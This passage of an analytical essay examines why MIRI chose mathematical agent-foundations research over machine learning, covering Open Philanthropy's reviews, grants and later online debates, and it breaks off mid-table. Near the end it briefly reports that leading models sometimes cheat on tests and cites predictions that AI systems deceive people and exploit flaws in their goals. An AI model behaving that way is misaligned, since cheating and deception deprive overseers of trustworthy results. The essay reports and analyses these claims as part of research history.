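For example, suppose a program multiplies its input by a single number, w, and should turn 2 into 6. If w starts at 1, the output is 2, which is off by 4, so the squared error is 16. The squared error falls as w rises, so the procedure raises w in proportion to how steeply the squared error is falling. With a step size of 0.1, w rises to 2.6 and the squared error drops to 0.64. The next step raises w to 2.92 and cuts the squared error to about 0.03. After a few more steps, w is very close to 3.

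A large network has a vast number of such values, and the procedure keeps whatever reduces the error, whether or not anyone can understand it. MIRI worried about this opacity, and also that gradient descent could produce a machine whose goals only partly overlapped with the ones its makers had trained it for. Evolution also works by small improvements, and although it selected human beings for passing on their genes, it produced people who like ice cream and video games and use birth control.

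The alternative was meant to be as broadly applicable as gradient descent, but easier to understand and direct. MIRI didn't expect it to match ordinary machine learning in speed or efficiency, or to classify images any time soon. Another theme was finding parts of thinking that could be made transparent without returning to old-fashioned AI built from hand-written symbols. A further theme was running experiments on deeper safety problems than anyone had yet put into software.

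MIRI's staff tested their intuitions by writing programs, many of them in Haskell, a language popular with mathematically minded programmers. They often thought about the code in terms of type theory, a branch of logic that sorts expressions into types and rules out combinations that make no sense. MIRI kept most of the results secret by default, partly because it feared publishing them might help people build more capable AI. Outsiders therefore had to rely largely on MIRI's own description of the work.

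### What the engineers changed

MIRI now sought people who "natively think in math or code" and who were about as good as Google's best programmers. They didn't need a doctorate, research experience or a background in machine learning. MIRI also ran workshops for computer scientists and paid people to study machine learning for three months so that they could move into AI safety.

Some of the recruits knew machine learning. MIRI (2019) introduced Jeremy Schlatter, an engineer who had worked at OpenAI on a program that learned to play the video game Dota 2, and Seraphina Nix, a mathematics student who had done research on deep reinforcement learning. By then MIRI had added eight research staff in two years, and Nix was due to become the ninth. MIRI still intended its main new project to avoid gradient descent.

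This favours the strategy explanation. MIRI had new skills, more money and a much larger team, and it still thought the usual way of training networks was the wrong basis for safe AI. The order of events also supports this explanation. Fallenstein had begun a forerunner of the research around 2015, and the other main ideas came from Yudkowsky and Soares. MIRI recruited engineers because it already had work for them, so they can't have been the source of the topic.

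The evidence is weaker because the newcomers weren't choosing the direction. They were joining a programme designed by three people who had been at MIRI for years and whose training and tastes hadn't changed. MIRI had relaxed its demand that recruits share its research taste, but it still wanted a fairly close match. It said that its programmers tended to be interested in type theory, formal logic or probability, and it promised applicants work with clear tests of success, such as whether a program passes its type checks or a proof is complete. Taylor had felt the lack of such tests in the machine learning agenda.

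One recruit, Evan Hubinger, worked on a different subject, how to ensure that a trained system pursues the goal it was trained for. In 2020 he published a comparison of eleven proposals for building safe AI, most of them for machine learning systems. MIRI gave its researchers a good deal of freedom, and Soares's colleagues were enthusiastic about Hubinger's work. So an individual could work on machine learning at MIRI without changing what its leaders considered most promising.

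### How the new research ended

At the end of 2019, Soares said he was disappointed that progress had been slower than he expected, but he felt less confused every week and expected exciting results reasonably soon. A year later, in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy*, he wrote that the project had "largely failed". Neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. He didn't know whether they had carried it out badly, the subject was too difficult or the underlying theory was wrong. They had also been moving too slowly, given how soon they thought general AI might arrive.

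MIRI had spent three years assembling a team for the project, but gave the project up when its leaders stopped believing in it. It let some staff continue trying to rescue the research, and others moved to new experiments. Some left because MIRI was abandoning work "they were particularly suited for". An institute that chose its topics to suit its staff would have been reluctant to abandon that work.

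Soares and his colleagues didn't turn to machine learning instead. They were still pessimistic about most other proposals for making AI safe, and said that whatever they tried next probably wouldn't resemble the approaches popular elsewhere. By then MIRI had no favoured alternative of its own to protect, and it employed people who could have worked on neural networks, so a lack of skill can hardly explain the decision. Its leaders' pessimism about the other proposals seems to have kept them away. They may have been right, or they may have been too attached to an old judgement to reconsider it.

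## Outside reviewers' judgments and the reviewers' own specialisms

In 2016, while deciding how much money to give MIRI, Open Philanthropy asked outside experts to examine MIRI's mathematics in detail. It requested MIRI's most noteworthy results from the previous 18 months, preferably by newer staff, because it wanted to know what another hire would add. MIRI sent four papers and an unpublished result called logical induction.

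Two of Open Philanthropy's four technical advisers (Christopher Olah, Dario Amodei, Jacob Steinhardt and Paul Christiano) read each paper. Open Philanthropy also recruited seven computer science professors and a graduate student as outside reviewers. Only Christiano and Daniel Dewey reviewed the unpublished result. Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, also spent about 100 hours trying to understand how MIRI's agenda might make AI safer. At the end, the staff and advisers met for a day to compare their impressions.

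The academics judged only the quality of the research, while the advisers also judged whether it mattered for safety, which was what MIRI and its critics disagreed about. Amodei and Steinhardt had already argued against MIRI's strategy in 2013, as had Holden Karnofsky, who had since become Open Philanthropy's executive director.

### Relevance and progress

The advisers generally didn't think solving MIRI's research problems would be crucial for making AI safe. They agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led within 20 years to transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. But some thought versions of MIRI's approach could be very valuable if pursued well, and Open Philanthropy called its low opinion of the agenda's potential "particularly tentative".

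Most reviewers found the papers technically non-trivial but unimpressive. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years.

MIRI had expected something like this. Before the review, Soares sent Open Philanthropy his forecasts of how the outside reviewers would react, and published them in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers* (Soares, 2016). The table compares his forecasts with the reviewers' judgments. Most of the reviews are in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016).

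| Paper | Soares's forecast: bad / middling / good | Outside reviewers' opinion |
|---|---|---|
| *Inductive Coherence* | 20% / 60% / 20% | Neither reviewer was much impressed |
| *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* | 35% / 57% / 8% | One found gaps in the proof; the other thought it added very little |
| *Optimal Predictors* | 40% / 35% / 25% | Very mixed |
| *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* | 25% / 65% / 10% | The one reviewer was impressed |

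He was most wrong about the last paper, which is about getting HOL, a formal logic used in proof-checking software, to reason about its own proofs. The reviewer estimated that only about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately.

MIRI had also told Open Philanthropy that, without much more time to discuss the work, reviewers would probably be unimpressed even if MIRI had made substantial progress. If that was true, the lukewarm reviews are weak evidence about MIRI's progress. However, a group doing poor work could have made the same prediction and been right.

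In an email he wrote before the review, Yudkowsky said he expected the ideas that would eventually make AI safe to be very simple, so a reviewer who hadn't struggled with the problem would think they were obvious. Where MIRI's proofs looked difficult, he wrote, its researchers were "flailing around" in a subject they didn't yet understand. He thought most of the benefit came from stating problems clearly enough for people to see that they were open. This is the tractability explanation again, and he doesn't sound like someone who chose problems to show off his mathematics.

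### A dispute with a specialist

*Asymptotic Convergence* was the paper closest to machine learning. It concerns a program that learns to predict the results of long computations but gets feedback on its predictions after longer and longer delays. One reviewer knew the research on delayed feedback well enough to list nine earlier works, and asked why MIRI hadn't tried the simplest standard method, which gives each of several forecasters less weight as its errors accumulate.

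Soares answered that the paper contained an example designed to defeat that method. A version with invented numbers works like this:

1. Someone tosses a fair coin, and the program has to predict the result over and over before it sees any of the answers. The first toss counts once, the next 10 times, the next 100 times, and so on.
2. One forecaster always predicts heads, another always predicts tails, and a third always says 50%, which is the best anyone can do.
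3. The toss that counts 1,000 times lands heads. If the penalty is the square of the error, the 50% forecaster picks up a penalty of 250 and the heads forecaster none. The earlier tosses counted only 111 times altogether, so they can't cancel this lead.
4. The standard method now trusts the heads forecaster almost completely. It predicts heads for the next toss, which counts 10,000 times and is as likely to land tails.

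Soares had a good answer to this objection, but the reviewer had also found several faults in the main proof. Soares had said he'd be quite surprised if anyone called the result incorrect. He accepted that the proof was "a bit lax", and Taylor published clarifications. He also admitted that the paper's notation was stranger than necessary, because "we aren't natives to this subfield". MIRI's researchers were outsiders even in the most mathematical part of machine learning, which fits the skills explanation.

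The other outside reviewer thought a competent graduate student could derive the main results in a day or two, and didn't expect them to lead to significant further work. They had already led to such work. *Inductive Coherence* showed how to assign probabilities that respect logic, so that the probabilities of claims known to exclude each other never add up to more than 1. *Asymptotic Convergence* showed how to learn from patterns, so that someone who has seen many digits of π considers a distant digit as likely to be 3 as 5. Simple versions of the two methods were incompatible, and MIRI's attempts to combine them produced logical induction. MIRI (2016) argued that this made the earlier papers more important than the reviewers had thought.

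### The grant and the warning about machine learning

Open Philanthropy had considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more full-time researchers. It gave $500,000 for one year instead. It still made a grant because it was unsure of its own assessment, valued having researchers with unusual approaches, and credited MIRI with describing the problem of giving AI the right goals when few others were discussing it. It also hoped MIRI's research would improve now that some staff were following the AAMLS agenda.

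Open Philanthropy was unsure about that agenda too, and warned twice that MIRI's comparative advantage might be smaller there. It thought MIRI's staff, apart from Taylor, had very little practical experience of machine learning. This slightly understated the experience of LaVictoire, who had done applied machine learning at Quixey. Open Philanthropy considered the lack of experience a problem because it suspected that safety research would be most effective when closely tied to the latest machine learning, though it called this an intuition.

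Open Philanthropy therefore had doubts about both the mathematics MIRI was doing and MIRI's ability to do the kind of work Open Philanthropy preferred. Its warning supports the premise of the skills explanation, that MIRI was better suited to mathematics than to machine learning, but it isn't evidence of why MIRI chose mathematics.

Soares gave MIRI's own reason for leaving machine learning problems to others when he replied to one of the advisers. The adviser's example of the research they would like to see concerned Q-learning, a common method of training a system by reward, which tends to overestimate how good its options are. It picks the option with the highest estimate, and that estimate is often too high by chance. Double Q-learning reduces the problem by using one set of estimates to choose an option and another to score it.

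Soares agreed that this was a good kind of research. He thought machine learning researchers were well placed to do it, so MIRI would add more by working on problems they were likely to neglect. He also agreed with the advisers that people probably wouldn't have a principled understanding of how the first smarter-than-human AI systems reasoned. But he thought such systems would be much harder to make safe without that understanding, and that basic research had a better chance of changing which kind of AI came first.

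This is a clear statement of the strategy explanation in answer to a specific machine learning alternative. But it came more than three years after MIRI chose mathematics, so it is better evidence of why MIRI continued than of why it began.

### Dewey's estimate and the larger grant

Dewey published his own assessment of highly reliable agent design in 2017. He guessed there was about a 25% chance that a theory of it would apply to early advanced AI. Few AI researchers were enthusiastic about the work, and he took this as further evidence against it. He estimated about a 20% chance that a mature theory would significantly help people build safe AI if they did little other safety research. But he was about 75% confident that other research was more promising, especially training systems to reason in ways that people approve of, so he lowered his estimate to about 10%.

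Dewey's main objection was that theories of this kind had a poor record. For example, he knew of no case in which anyone had used AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power, to design or repair a real AI system. Soares replied that the work was meant to help more generally, by preventing small early mistakes that are hard to undo. He compared such mistakes to a decision in the early 1970s about how the programming language C marks the end of a piece of text, which was still causing security holes decades later.

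Dewey may have been judging the work by a more ambitious aim than MIRI had. *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path to Artificial Intelligence Safety* (Rice and Manheim, 2022) distinguishes four arguments for such work. In the most ambitious, the goal is a theory that could predict the behaviour of any AI system, including an opaque neural network. Rice and Manheim noted that some critics, including Dewey, seemed to attribute this argument to MIRI, but they found no MIRI researcher who had made it. MIRI's staff more often argued that people were too confused about reasoning and agency to make AI safe, and that reducing the confusion would help even without a precise theory.

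Dewey had considered whether AI researchers were ignoring MIRI for social reasons. He thought its decision theory was a very significant step forward in philosophy, yet few professional philosophers had taken it up, so good work could go unnoticed. But AI researchers had taken an interest in other topics MIRI proposed, including corrigibility, which made him think they were ignoring the rest on its merits.

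He didn't go as low as 1%, because he respected MIRI's researchers and some of them were far more optimistic. He still wanted funders to support some of this work, since few other people would do it if MIRI stopped. But his estimate was not independent of the 2016 review. The advisers' opinions were probably his most important evidence of what researchers thought, and he relied heavily on Christiano's writing for the alternative he preferred.

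In October 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years. Open Philanthropy had received a very positive review of logical induction from a machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation in that field and an interest in AI safety. It had previously found nobody comparably qualified who was as excited about MIRI's research. It had also made several more AI safety grants by then, so it worried less that a large grant to MIRI would look like a strong endorsement of MIRI's approach.

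Still, this was only one enthusiast, found after a long search, and Open Philanthropy said that its advisers' views, on balance, left it sceptical of the research. The size of the grant also depended on MIRI's budget. According to MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017), $1.25 million a year was half of a conservative estimate of what MIRI could usefully spend, and MIRI had to be able to raise the other half elsewhere. When Open Philanthropy later added $2,652,500 over two years, it saw the arguments for and against much as before, and a committee set the figure.

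### The critics' own training

The skills argument also applies to the advisers. Olah at Google Brain, Amodei at OpenAI and Steinhardt at Stanford all worked on machine learning. Christiano had studied theoretical computer science for his doctorate, according to 80,000 Hours, a careers charity. All four had just written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with two colleagues, and Open Philanthropy had already said it wanted to fund work on the problems in that paper. When asked for better approaches than *Asymptotic Convergence*, one adviser recommended papers by Christiano, Steinhardt and others, but admitted that the list was very biased.

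In 2018 Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, explained in *Comment on decision theory* that MIRI studied the subject because it was confused about what good reasoning is, and didn't expect future AI systems to run on decision theory. Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, evidently wrote a reply in which he agreed with much of this but said he wouldn't switch to decision theory, partly because he had a comparative advantage in machine learning. He also doubted that the first powerful AI systems would resemble the reasoners MIRI studied, or that anyone would solve MIRI's problems before they arrived. He hoped to make those early systems safe with machine learning methods and then use them to help with the theory, which he thought might be necessary for AI much more powerful than people.

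Muehlhauser had said much the same about MIRI in 2014, when he considered telling academics that it had chosen its focus partly because of comparative advantage. Shah's remark doesn't show that his forecasts about AI were only an excuse for staying in machine learning, and the fact that MIRI's mathematicians did mathematical work is no better evidence that its argument from opacity was an excuse.

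A reviewer's judgment can also match their specialism because people study what they already think is important. Amodei was a biophysicist when he criticised MIRI in 2013 and moved into machine learning afterwards, so his later career can't explain his earlier opinion. Taylor had studied machine learning but preferred theory. Both cases suggest that training is a poor guide to a person's opinion.

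The reviewers didn't consistently favour papers on their own subjects. The reviewer who knew theorem-proving software liked the paper about it, but the one who knew online learning was among the harshest critics of the online learning paper. One reviewer of *Inductive Coherence* was studying a related problem, how to make good decisions with limited computing power, and thought MIRI's version less interesting. This reviewer had also skimmed two or three other MIRI papers and wrote that their authors had "no real computer science sensibilities". Familiarity with the subject seems to have made these reviewers more demanding.

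Christiano tended to be the most optimistic of the advisers about MIRI's work. Open Philanthropy pointed out that he had been thinking about the subject longest and suggested that he might understand the problem better. If so, the other advisers might have become more favourable with time, as MIRI claimed. But he was also the most theoretical of the four by training, and he had worked with MIRI's researchers. Open Philanthropy had favoured papers by newer staff partly to avoid asking him to judge his own collaborations. One person's case isn't enough to separate these explanations. His optimism was also only relative, since one adviser who doubted that self-reference would trouble practical AI systems cited one of Christiano's essays in support.

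The reviewers' judgements of quality are weak evidence of why MIRI chose its problems, since either a strategy or a taste for mathematics could have led to good or weak results. The reviews count slightly against the idea that MIRI's researchers chose problems they could excel at, because most reviewers saw fairly easy proofs about questions that struck them as odd. But most of the researchers were recent hires and may have hoped to do better.

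Soares's replies are better evidence of motive than the reviewers' marks. Besides giving strategic reasons, he wrote that deciding which gaps in existing theory to investigate was "very much a question of mathematical intuition". He thought this was one reason MIRI's discussions with Open Philanthropy had needed to go so deep, since such intuitions are very hard to pass on. By his account, MIRI looked for gaps in the theory of reasoning for strategic reasons and chose among them partly by mathematical judgement.

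## What researchers and critics said afterwards

At the end of 2020 Soares announced that MIRI's secret research had largely failed. Within a year, researchers were arguing online about why MIRI had worked the way it did. They described motives that MIRI had left out of its published plans, but they did so knowing that deep learning had succeeded and MIRI's project hadn't. Some of them still worked for MIRI, and others had left it or felt that it looked down on them. A motive someone recalled in 2021 is much more credible if MIRI's leaders had also mentioned it in 2013.

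Yudkowsky started the argument in September 2021, in a chat published as *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*. He said that almost everyone in AI safety was avoiding the hard problems, and that much of their work seemed to him "mostly fake or pointless or predictable". He made exceptions for a few people, including Christiano, Olah and Taylor. He also complained that researchers like projects they know will succeed and lead to a paper. Critics make a similar complaint about MIRI and its theorems.

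### Whether MIRI had contempt for experiments

Adam Shimi, a safety researcher, posted what he called a rant in the comments under *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*. He wrote that anyone discussing AI safety with machine learning researchers had to make clear that they didn't share "MIRI's contempt with experimental work" or its devotion to decision theory and logic. He had mentored three capable people who thought they needed to learn far more mathematics before they could contribute anything. In his view, MIRI's leaders had let fascinating puzzles distract them and were too attached to their own framing of the problem to change it when deep learning took off. His account is a version of the explanation that MIRI avoided machine learning because its researchers were mathematicians, but it emphasizes their taste more than their training.

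Bensinger, who works in communications at MIRI but comments in his own name, replied that the charge of contempt was "just obviously false". He said MIRI had always been eager to test important questions by running software, and had moved many of its resources to such research more than four years earlier. But he conceded that MIRI was "super not into most ML alignment work", and that it had once put almost all its research effort into highly reliable agent design and similar topics. He had reason to play this down, so his concession is good evidence of what MIRI did, though not of its reasons.

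Shah, who works on AI safety at DeepMind, thought Bensinger was misjudging how MIRI looked from outside. He listed what an outsider could see:

- Much of MIRI's published work centred on decision theory and logic.
- MIRI had given the AAMLS agenda a lower priority, and the people working on it had left.
- Almost all Shah knew about the secret research was that it involved Haskell programmers.
- Yudkowsky often said that people doing machine learning work were pursuing dead ends, with the possible exception of Olah.
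- MIRI had praised very few experiments. One was a result Shah considered extremely predictable, and others came from Redwood Research, a safety organisation whose founders had close ties to MIRI.

Shah didn't particularly agree with Shimi, but he wasn't surprised that someone could honestly hold that opinion. MIRI was partly responsible for that opinion because it had kept secret most of the experimental work that Bensinger was now citing.

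The departures from the AAMLS team are weaker evidence than they seem. One former member replied that their reasons for leaving MIRI were personal and "not in any way an indictment of MIRI", and still considered MIRI the adults in the field. Taylor had said she stopped working on the agenda because progress was slow and she preferred theory. Neither said that MIRI had discouraged them from studying machine learning.

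Bensinger asked Shimi whether he had meant what he wrote. Shimi said he had, with "slight caveats": he would add some other mathematics to decision theory and logic, and he would leave Redwood's experiments out of the work MIRI dismissed. Bensinger thought those were large exceptions. Shimi later apologised for his tone and for stating impressions as facts. The apology is weak evidence that his criticism was wrong, because he had said at the start that there was a taboo on criticising MIRI and Yudkowsky too harshly. Another commenter later called the apology "an unhealthy obeisance" and accused Yudkowsky of belittling people who disagreed with him.

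### What MIRI thought experiments could show

One commenter thought Shimi and Bensinger mostly agreed about what MIRI had done but disagreed about what it would do if other people's research were different. If Shimi was right, MIRI would dismiss almost anything that looked like a machine learning experiment, but if Bensinger was right, it would welcome experiments that bore on the central problem and whose results Yudkowsky and Soares couldn't predict. The skills and strategy explanations differ in the same way.

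Another commenter suggested how to test this. He was evidently Steinhardt, MIRI's critic from 2013, since he cited one of Steinhardt's essays as his own. He predicted that MIRI's staff would consider almost any experimental result less informative than he did, and usually not worth the effort, but would value a few results more than he did. He offered to bet on it.

Bensinger expected the same pattern, but suspected MIRI was pessimistic about most safety research, including theory. He gave two reasons it might be especially pessimistic about experiments. MIRI trusted theoretical reasoning more than most researchers did, so an experiment often confirmed something Yudkowsky was already sure of. It also thought general AI would be a peculiar kind of AI, not just a stronger version of existing systems, so results from them might not apply.

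Steinhardt replied that insights come much more easily once people can quickly try many things and see what happens. He said he had once relied too heavily on past trends in AI continuing, and thought most machine learning researchers still did. He was more pessimistic than MIRI about highly reliable agent design, but acknowledged "selection effects", presumably meaning that people go into subjects they already believe in.

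Yudkowsky evidently then considered an experiment on whether larger models cope better or worse with unfamiliar data. He said neither result would change his view of the main danger. He wanted to learn something new and relevant from experiments, and he thought researchers wouldn't see anything like the full problem "until you are just about ready to die". He had made much the same objection to testing in 2013, before deep learning succeeded.

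However, he seems to have been stricter with experiments than with logic. He had valued the Löbian obstacle as a starting point even though he expected it to prove irrelevant, and an experiment on neural networks might have been useful in the same way. By 2021 he expected general AI sooner and had less patience with research that was unlikely to succeed, which may explain some of the difference. The rest suggests that MIRI saw promise more easily in mathematical problems than in experimental ones.

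Yudkowsky didn't favour every mathematical approach, though. During the chat, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro proposed that nobody should deploy an AI system without a proof that its behaviour would stay within safe limits. For a robot butler that must not leave the house, you would formally describe the robot, its software and the house, then prove that the robot stays inside. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could prove a useful theorem of this kind about a machine built from "giant inscrutable vectors" of numbers. You might prove that its multiplications were accurate, but you still wouldn't know what it was trying to do.

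Yudkowsky followed the argument from opacity even though it ruled out a use of mathematics that should have appealed to MIRI. Someone who simply liked proofs would have been more receptive to that use. This favours the strategy explanation, but only for 2021, when Yudkowsky could already see how far deep learning had gone.

An Anthropic employee who had studied software verification was even more sceptical of proofs. He offered $1,000 for a proof about a neural network that recognises handwritten digits with at least 99% accuracy. The proof had to show, without running the network, how much the probability it assigns to any digit could change if a single pixel changed by the smallest possible amount. He meant this to be far easier than proving that a general AI is safe.

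Other commenters were more hopeful about theory. One pointed out that support vector machines, an older learning method, also consist of long lists of numbers, yet people have a good theory of how they work. This commenter thought the bigger problem was that no one had a satisfactory definition of an agent, or of what it means for an agent to have the right goals. On this view, the opacity of neural networks was a reason to study the mathematics of learning.

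### The street light

In April 2022 a critic, apparently Vanessa Kosoy, complained that MIRI had been "very gung-ho" about logic and causal networks but had "mostly ignored learning theory", the mathematical study of learning from data. Kosoy worked on a learning-based theory of agents, so she had reason to think that MIRI neglected her subject. She also had reason to be polite about it, because MIRI funded her as a research associate, though it did not employ her.

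The complaint doesn't fit the simplest form of the skills explanation. Learning theory consists of theorems, and MIRI had people who could prove them. Some had done so by 2016, in papers such as *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*. If MIRI mostly ignored the subject before then, its mathematicians can't have chosen topics just for being mathematical.

Yudkowsky rejected the criticism, replying, "We looked under some street lights where the light was better." He was alluding to an old joke about a man who loses his keys in the dark but looks for them under a street light because he can see better there. Yudkowsky thought the people "blundering around in the dark" weren't helping much, because they tended to keep going until they found a bad solution that met their own vague standards. MIRI had wanted to train people on problems where formal criteria would expose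 a wrong answer and even inexperienced thinkers would accept the criticism. Another commenter wrote that this "was explicitly the idea at the time".

The table compares his account with what he said in 2013.

| Yudkowsky's account in 2022 | What he said in 2013 |
|---|---|
| MIRI looked where the light was better | He valued the Löbian obstacle for being "crisp and mathy", and thought it would probably prove irrelevant |
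| Other people's efforts weren't much help | He said academics rarely chose the most important problems and stopped criticising their ideas when they turned to Friendly AI |
| Formal criteria expose wrong answers | He preferred to state a problem so that you can tell whether your proof works |
| MIRI wanted to train people | He wanted problems that others could work on, and hoped Fallenstein was developing the necessary skill, but his main stated aim was to learn how a system can reason about itself |

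The first three parts match well. Yudkowsky admitted in 2013 that the solution might lie elsewhere, so he didn't make up this excuse after the research failed. His email before Open Philanthropy's 2016 review, which stressed the value of stating problems clearly, also fits.

The emphasis on training seems to have come later. A training exercise can succeed without solving anything, so by 2022 "training" was a convenient way to describe research that hadn't produced a solution. He may still have had training in mind earlier and said so privately. MIRI was certainly trying to find and develop people who could do the research.

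Yudkowsky didn't mention opacity, even though the success of deep learning had made that argument sound much stronger by 2022 than it had in 2013. Someone looking for an impressive justification would probably have used it. His choice of a less flattering reason, which he had also given at the time, is good evidence for the tractability explanation.

However, his answer doesn't explain why MIRI neglected learning theory, where a faulty proof is as easy to recognise as in logic. The ease of spotting faulty proofs could have led MIRI to choose mathematics over experiments, but MIRI must have had some other reason to prefer logic to learning theory. One possibility is Yudkowsky's strategic interest in self-modification. Another is familiarity, since Soares admitted that MIRI's researchers were newcomers to the branch of learning theory they had tried.

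The reply, evidently from the same critic, asked whether Yudkowsky meant that the research had been practice for harder problems or that he had never had much hope of solving those. If it was practice, the critic wanted to know why MIRI hadn't moved on to the real problems. If Yudkowsky had been pessimistic from the start, the critic thought he was wrong, because mathematicians had already turned several vague ideas into successful theories without much experimental data, as with game theory, information theory and the theory of computation. The critic agreed that the street light had helped to define important problems, including Newcomb-like decisions and how to reason about a cleverer agent, "but it was not where the solutions are". The critic added that some people also had to blunder around in the dark, because science often advances when people try things out of curiosity.

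In *Interview with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy was more sympathetic to MIRI's starting point. She recalled that MIRI was already asking what mathematical theory could make AI safe before the deep learning revolution, when hardly anyone else was discussing the danger. That makes the choice of mathematics easier to understand, but does not explain why MIRI chose the particular mathematics it did.

### Recollections from inside MIRI

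Testimony from MIRI's staff is most useful when they gave it before they had a side to defend. Shlegeris answered questions from the public in *I'm Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA* in November 2019, while the secret research was still under way. Although he was one of the engineers MIRI had recruited, he said his technical work consisted mostly of thinking about various kinds of mathematics and writing related programs. He also wondered how anyone should work in a field where at least half the experts would think their research was misguided.

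Kmett, the Haskell programmer who joined in 2018, later helped build hardware for AI systems at Groq and then founded a hardware company, Positron AI. He says he wants to make such hardware more useful for "the kinds of things I think we can actually reason about". He kept that preference after he stopped depending on MIRI for a salary, so it wasn't just loyalty to an employer. But MIRI had recruited people who already had this preference, so it is hard to tell whether its research reflected a conviction about the right approach or the kind of people it hired.

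In 2021 Taylor published a memoir of a much unhappier time at and after MIRI. Soares replied that he thought she was truthfully reporting what she remembered but had misunderstood some of their conversations. For example, she recalled him saying that "we" had to use AI-designed nanotechnology to create an emulation of a human being. He said that this was his best concrete idea at the time, that he had no great confidence in it, and that by "we" he had meant humanity, not MIRI. She thanked him for being kind and for trying not to discourage criticism, but said she hadn't meant to imply that the plan was fixed or that MIRI had to carry it out.

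So two honest people could remember the same conversation differently after a few years. Taylor's 2017 note about the AAMLS agenda is better evidence of why she worked on theory than her later recollections. She wrote it soon after the events and before the public quarrel, and she admitted to a personal bias that didn't help her case.

One commenter on the memoir thought MIRI's public statements might discourage its researchers from questioning them. Yudkowsky had written on Twitter that people who knew how deep neural networks were solving their most important problems would "never stop screaming". The commenter imagined an economist working for a group whose leader said the same of taxes, and asked whether the economist would tell their boss if they found that some taxes were good for growth. Someone else objected that MIRI was a research organisation and had said almost nothing in public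 for four years. Hubinger's freedom to work on machine learning at MIRI also suggests that the pressure was limited.

In November 2021 a staff member, evidently Bensinger, explained why MIRI's leaders had turned away from agent foundations about four years earlier. Yudkowsky and Soares had come to think it somewhat more likely that general AI would arrive before 2035, and they doubted that anyone could work out the theory by then. They still thought progress on the theory would be useful, and Garrabrant continued to lead that work. This reason is strategic and consistent with what MIRI wrote in 2017.

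The reasons for starting the work were harder to establish. One reader said they had followed the subject for a decade without seeing anyone explain concretely how agent foundations would help make AI safe. Bensinger answered that existing theories of rational agents fail when an agent has to reason about itself, and that a theory without that fault might make other safety problems less confusing. His answer resembles Yudkowsky's interest in self-reference in 2013, but it is less ambitious than Fallenstein's hope at that time for proofs about every part of the machine.

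### Practical knowledge of AI

In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which warned that superhuman AI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. Because they were asking the public to trust their judgement, people again asked how much MIRI knew about real AI systems. One participant in the debate doubted that people at MIRI had systematically acquired "deep, hands-on technical understanding" of such systems, even on a small scale.

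Another outsider, who had worked in and around machine learning on and off since the 1990s, thought MIRI in the 2010s had made one of the field's classic mistakes by assuming that the inner workings of intelligence could be mostly legible. The outsider compared MIRI's papers to Cyc, a long-running attempt to build an AI out of logical rules and facts about the world.

In this account, researchers who worked on sound and images learned the lesson first because their data were obviously large arrays of numbers. A simple spam filter can still be easy to understand. Suppose the word "prize" appears in 20% of junk mail and 2% of other mail. Seeing it then multiplies the odds that a message is junk by ten, and you can list every word that counted against the message. A system that recognises speech or objects has no such list, and its training is much harder to follow. The outsider suggested putting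 a camera and a gripper on a small robot and trying to make it tell an apple from a Coke can. Anyone who did this would learn within a year that getting from pixels to objects always involves calculations nobody can read.

The comparison with Cyc was partly unfair. Another commenter pointed out that Yudkowsky had criticised Cyc and similar projects for many years. His hope for an elegant mathematical theory might be mistaken, but not in the same way as Cyc. The outsider, whose impression came mainly from the abstracts of MIRI's papers, accepted the correction. MIRI's leaders also hadn't assumed that the first general AI would be legible. In 2013 Muehlhauser expected machine learning to be the fastest route to general AI, but not a safe one.

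A third commenter made the same point with a story. In it, an AI trained by gradient descent has doomed humanity, and in the last few days a scholar looks back at the rule-based systems of the 1980s. The scholar reflects that these systems failed commercially but that their makers were "onto something", because people could probably have made such systems provably safe. The failure of legible AI shows that it is hard to build, but doesn't show that opaque AI is safe.

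The charge that MIRI lacked practical knowledge is better supported. In 2013 Yudkowsky thought neural networks had lost, and in 2016 few MIRI staff had much practical experience with machine learning. Several later recruits had some, but they had gained it before joining.

Sabien, who defended the book, answered the charge differently. He said events were confirming MIRI's predictions that AI systems would deceive people, develop drives of their own and exploit flaws in their goals, and he called these predictions "things we have been saying for years". Some of this has clearly happened, since leading models sometimes cheat on tests. His answer is a fair reply to anyone who thinks only people with practical experience can foresee such problems. But a supporter choosing examples afterwards is likely to remember the successes, and correct predictions don't show why MIRI did so little practical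 work.

The outsider thought MIRI exaggerated some of the dangers but was "still far too optimistic" about the chances of aligning AI at all, so they, at least, were not defending an optimistic view of machine learning.

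## How research priorities moved as the field's membership changed

In 2013 MIRI's mathematics made up a large part of AI safety research, but by 2025 most safety researchers were studying machine learning systems. Either people had changed their minds about what mattered, or newcomers with different training had outnumbered them. If many mathematicians switched to machine learning once deep learning had succeeded, their training can't have held them back much. If they kept doing mathematics while others joined the field, a lack of skills becomes a more plausible reason for MIRI's avoidance of machine learning, although a mathematician who still thought neural networks too opaque would also have kept doing mathematics.

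### Splitting the change in two

Demographers have a standard method for questions like this. A country's death rate can rise because people of each age are dying more often or because the population has got older, and the method works out how much each contributed. Here it is applied to safety research, with invented numbers:

- At first, 80% of researchers are mathematicians, and 10% of them work on machine learning. The other 20% are machine learning researchers, and 90% of them do. The share of all researchers working on machine learning is 8% + 18% = 26%.
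- Later, only 20% are mathematicians, and 30% of them work on machine learning. The other 80% are machine learning researchers, and 90% of them still do. The share is now 6% + 72% = 78%.

The share has risen by 52 percentage points. Applying the later rates to the original membership measures the effect of changed minds, and applying the original rates to the later membership measures the effect of changed membership.

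| | Mathematicians | Machine learning researchers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
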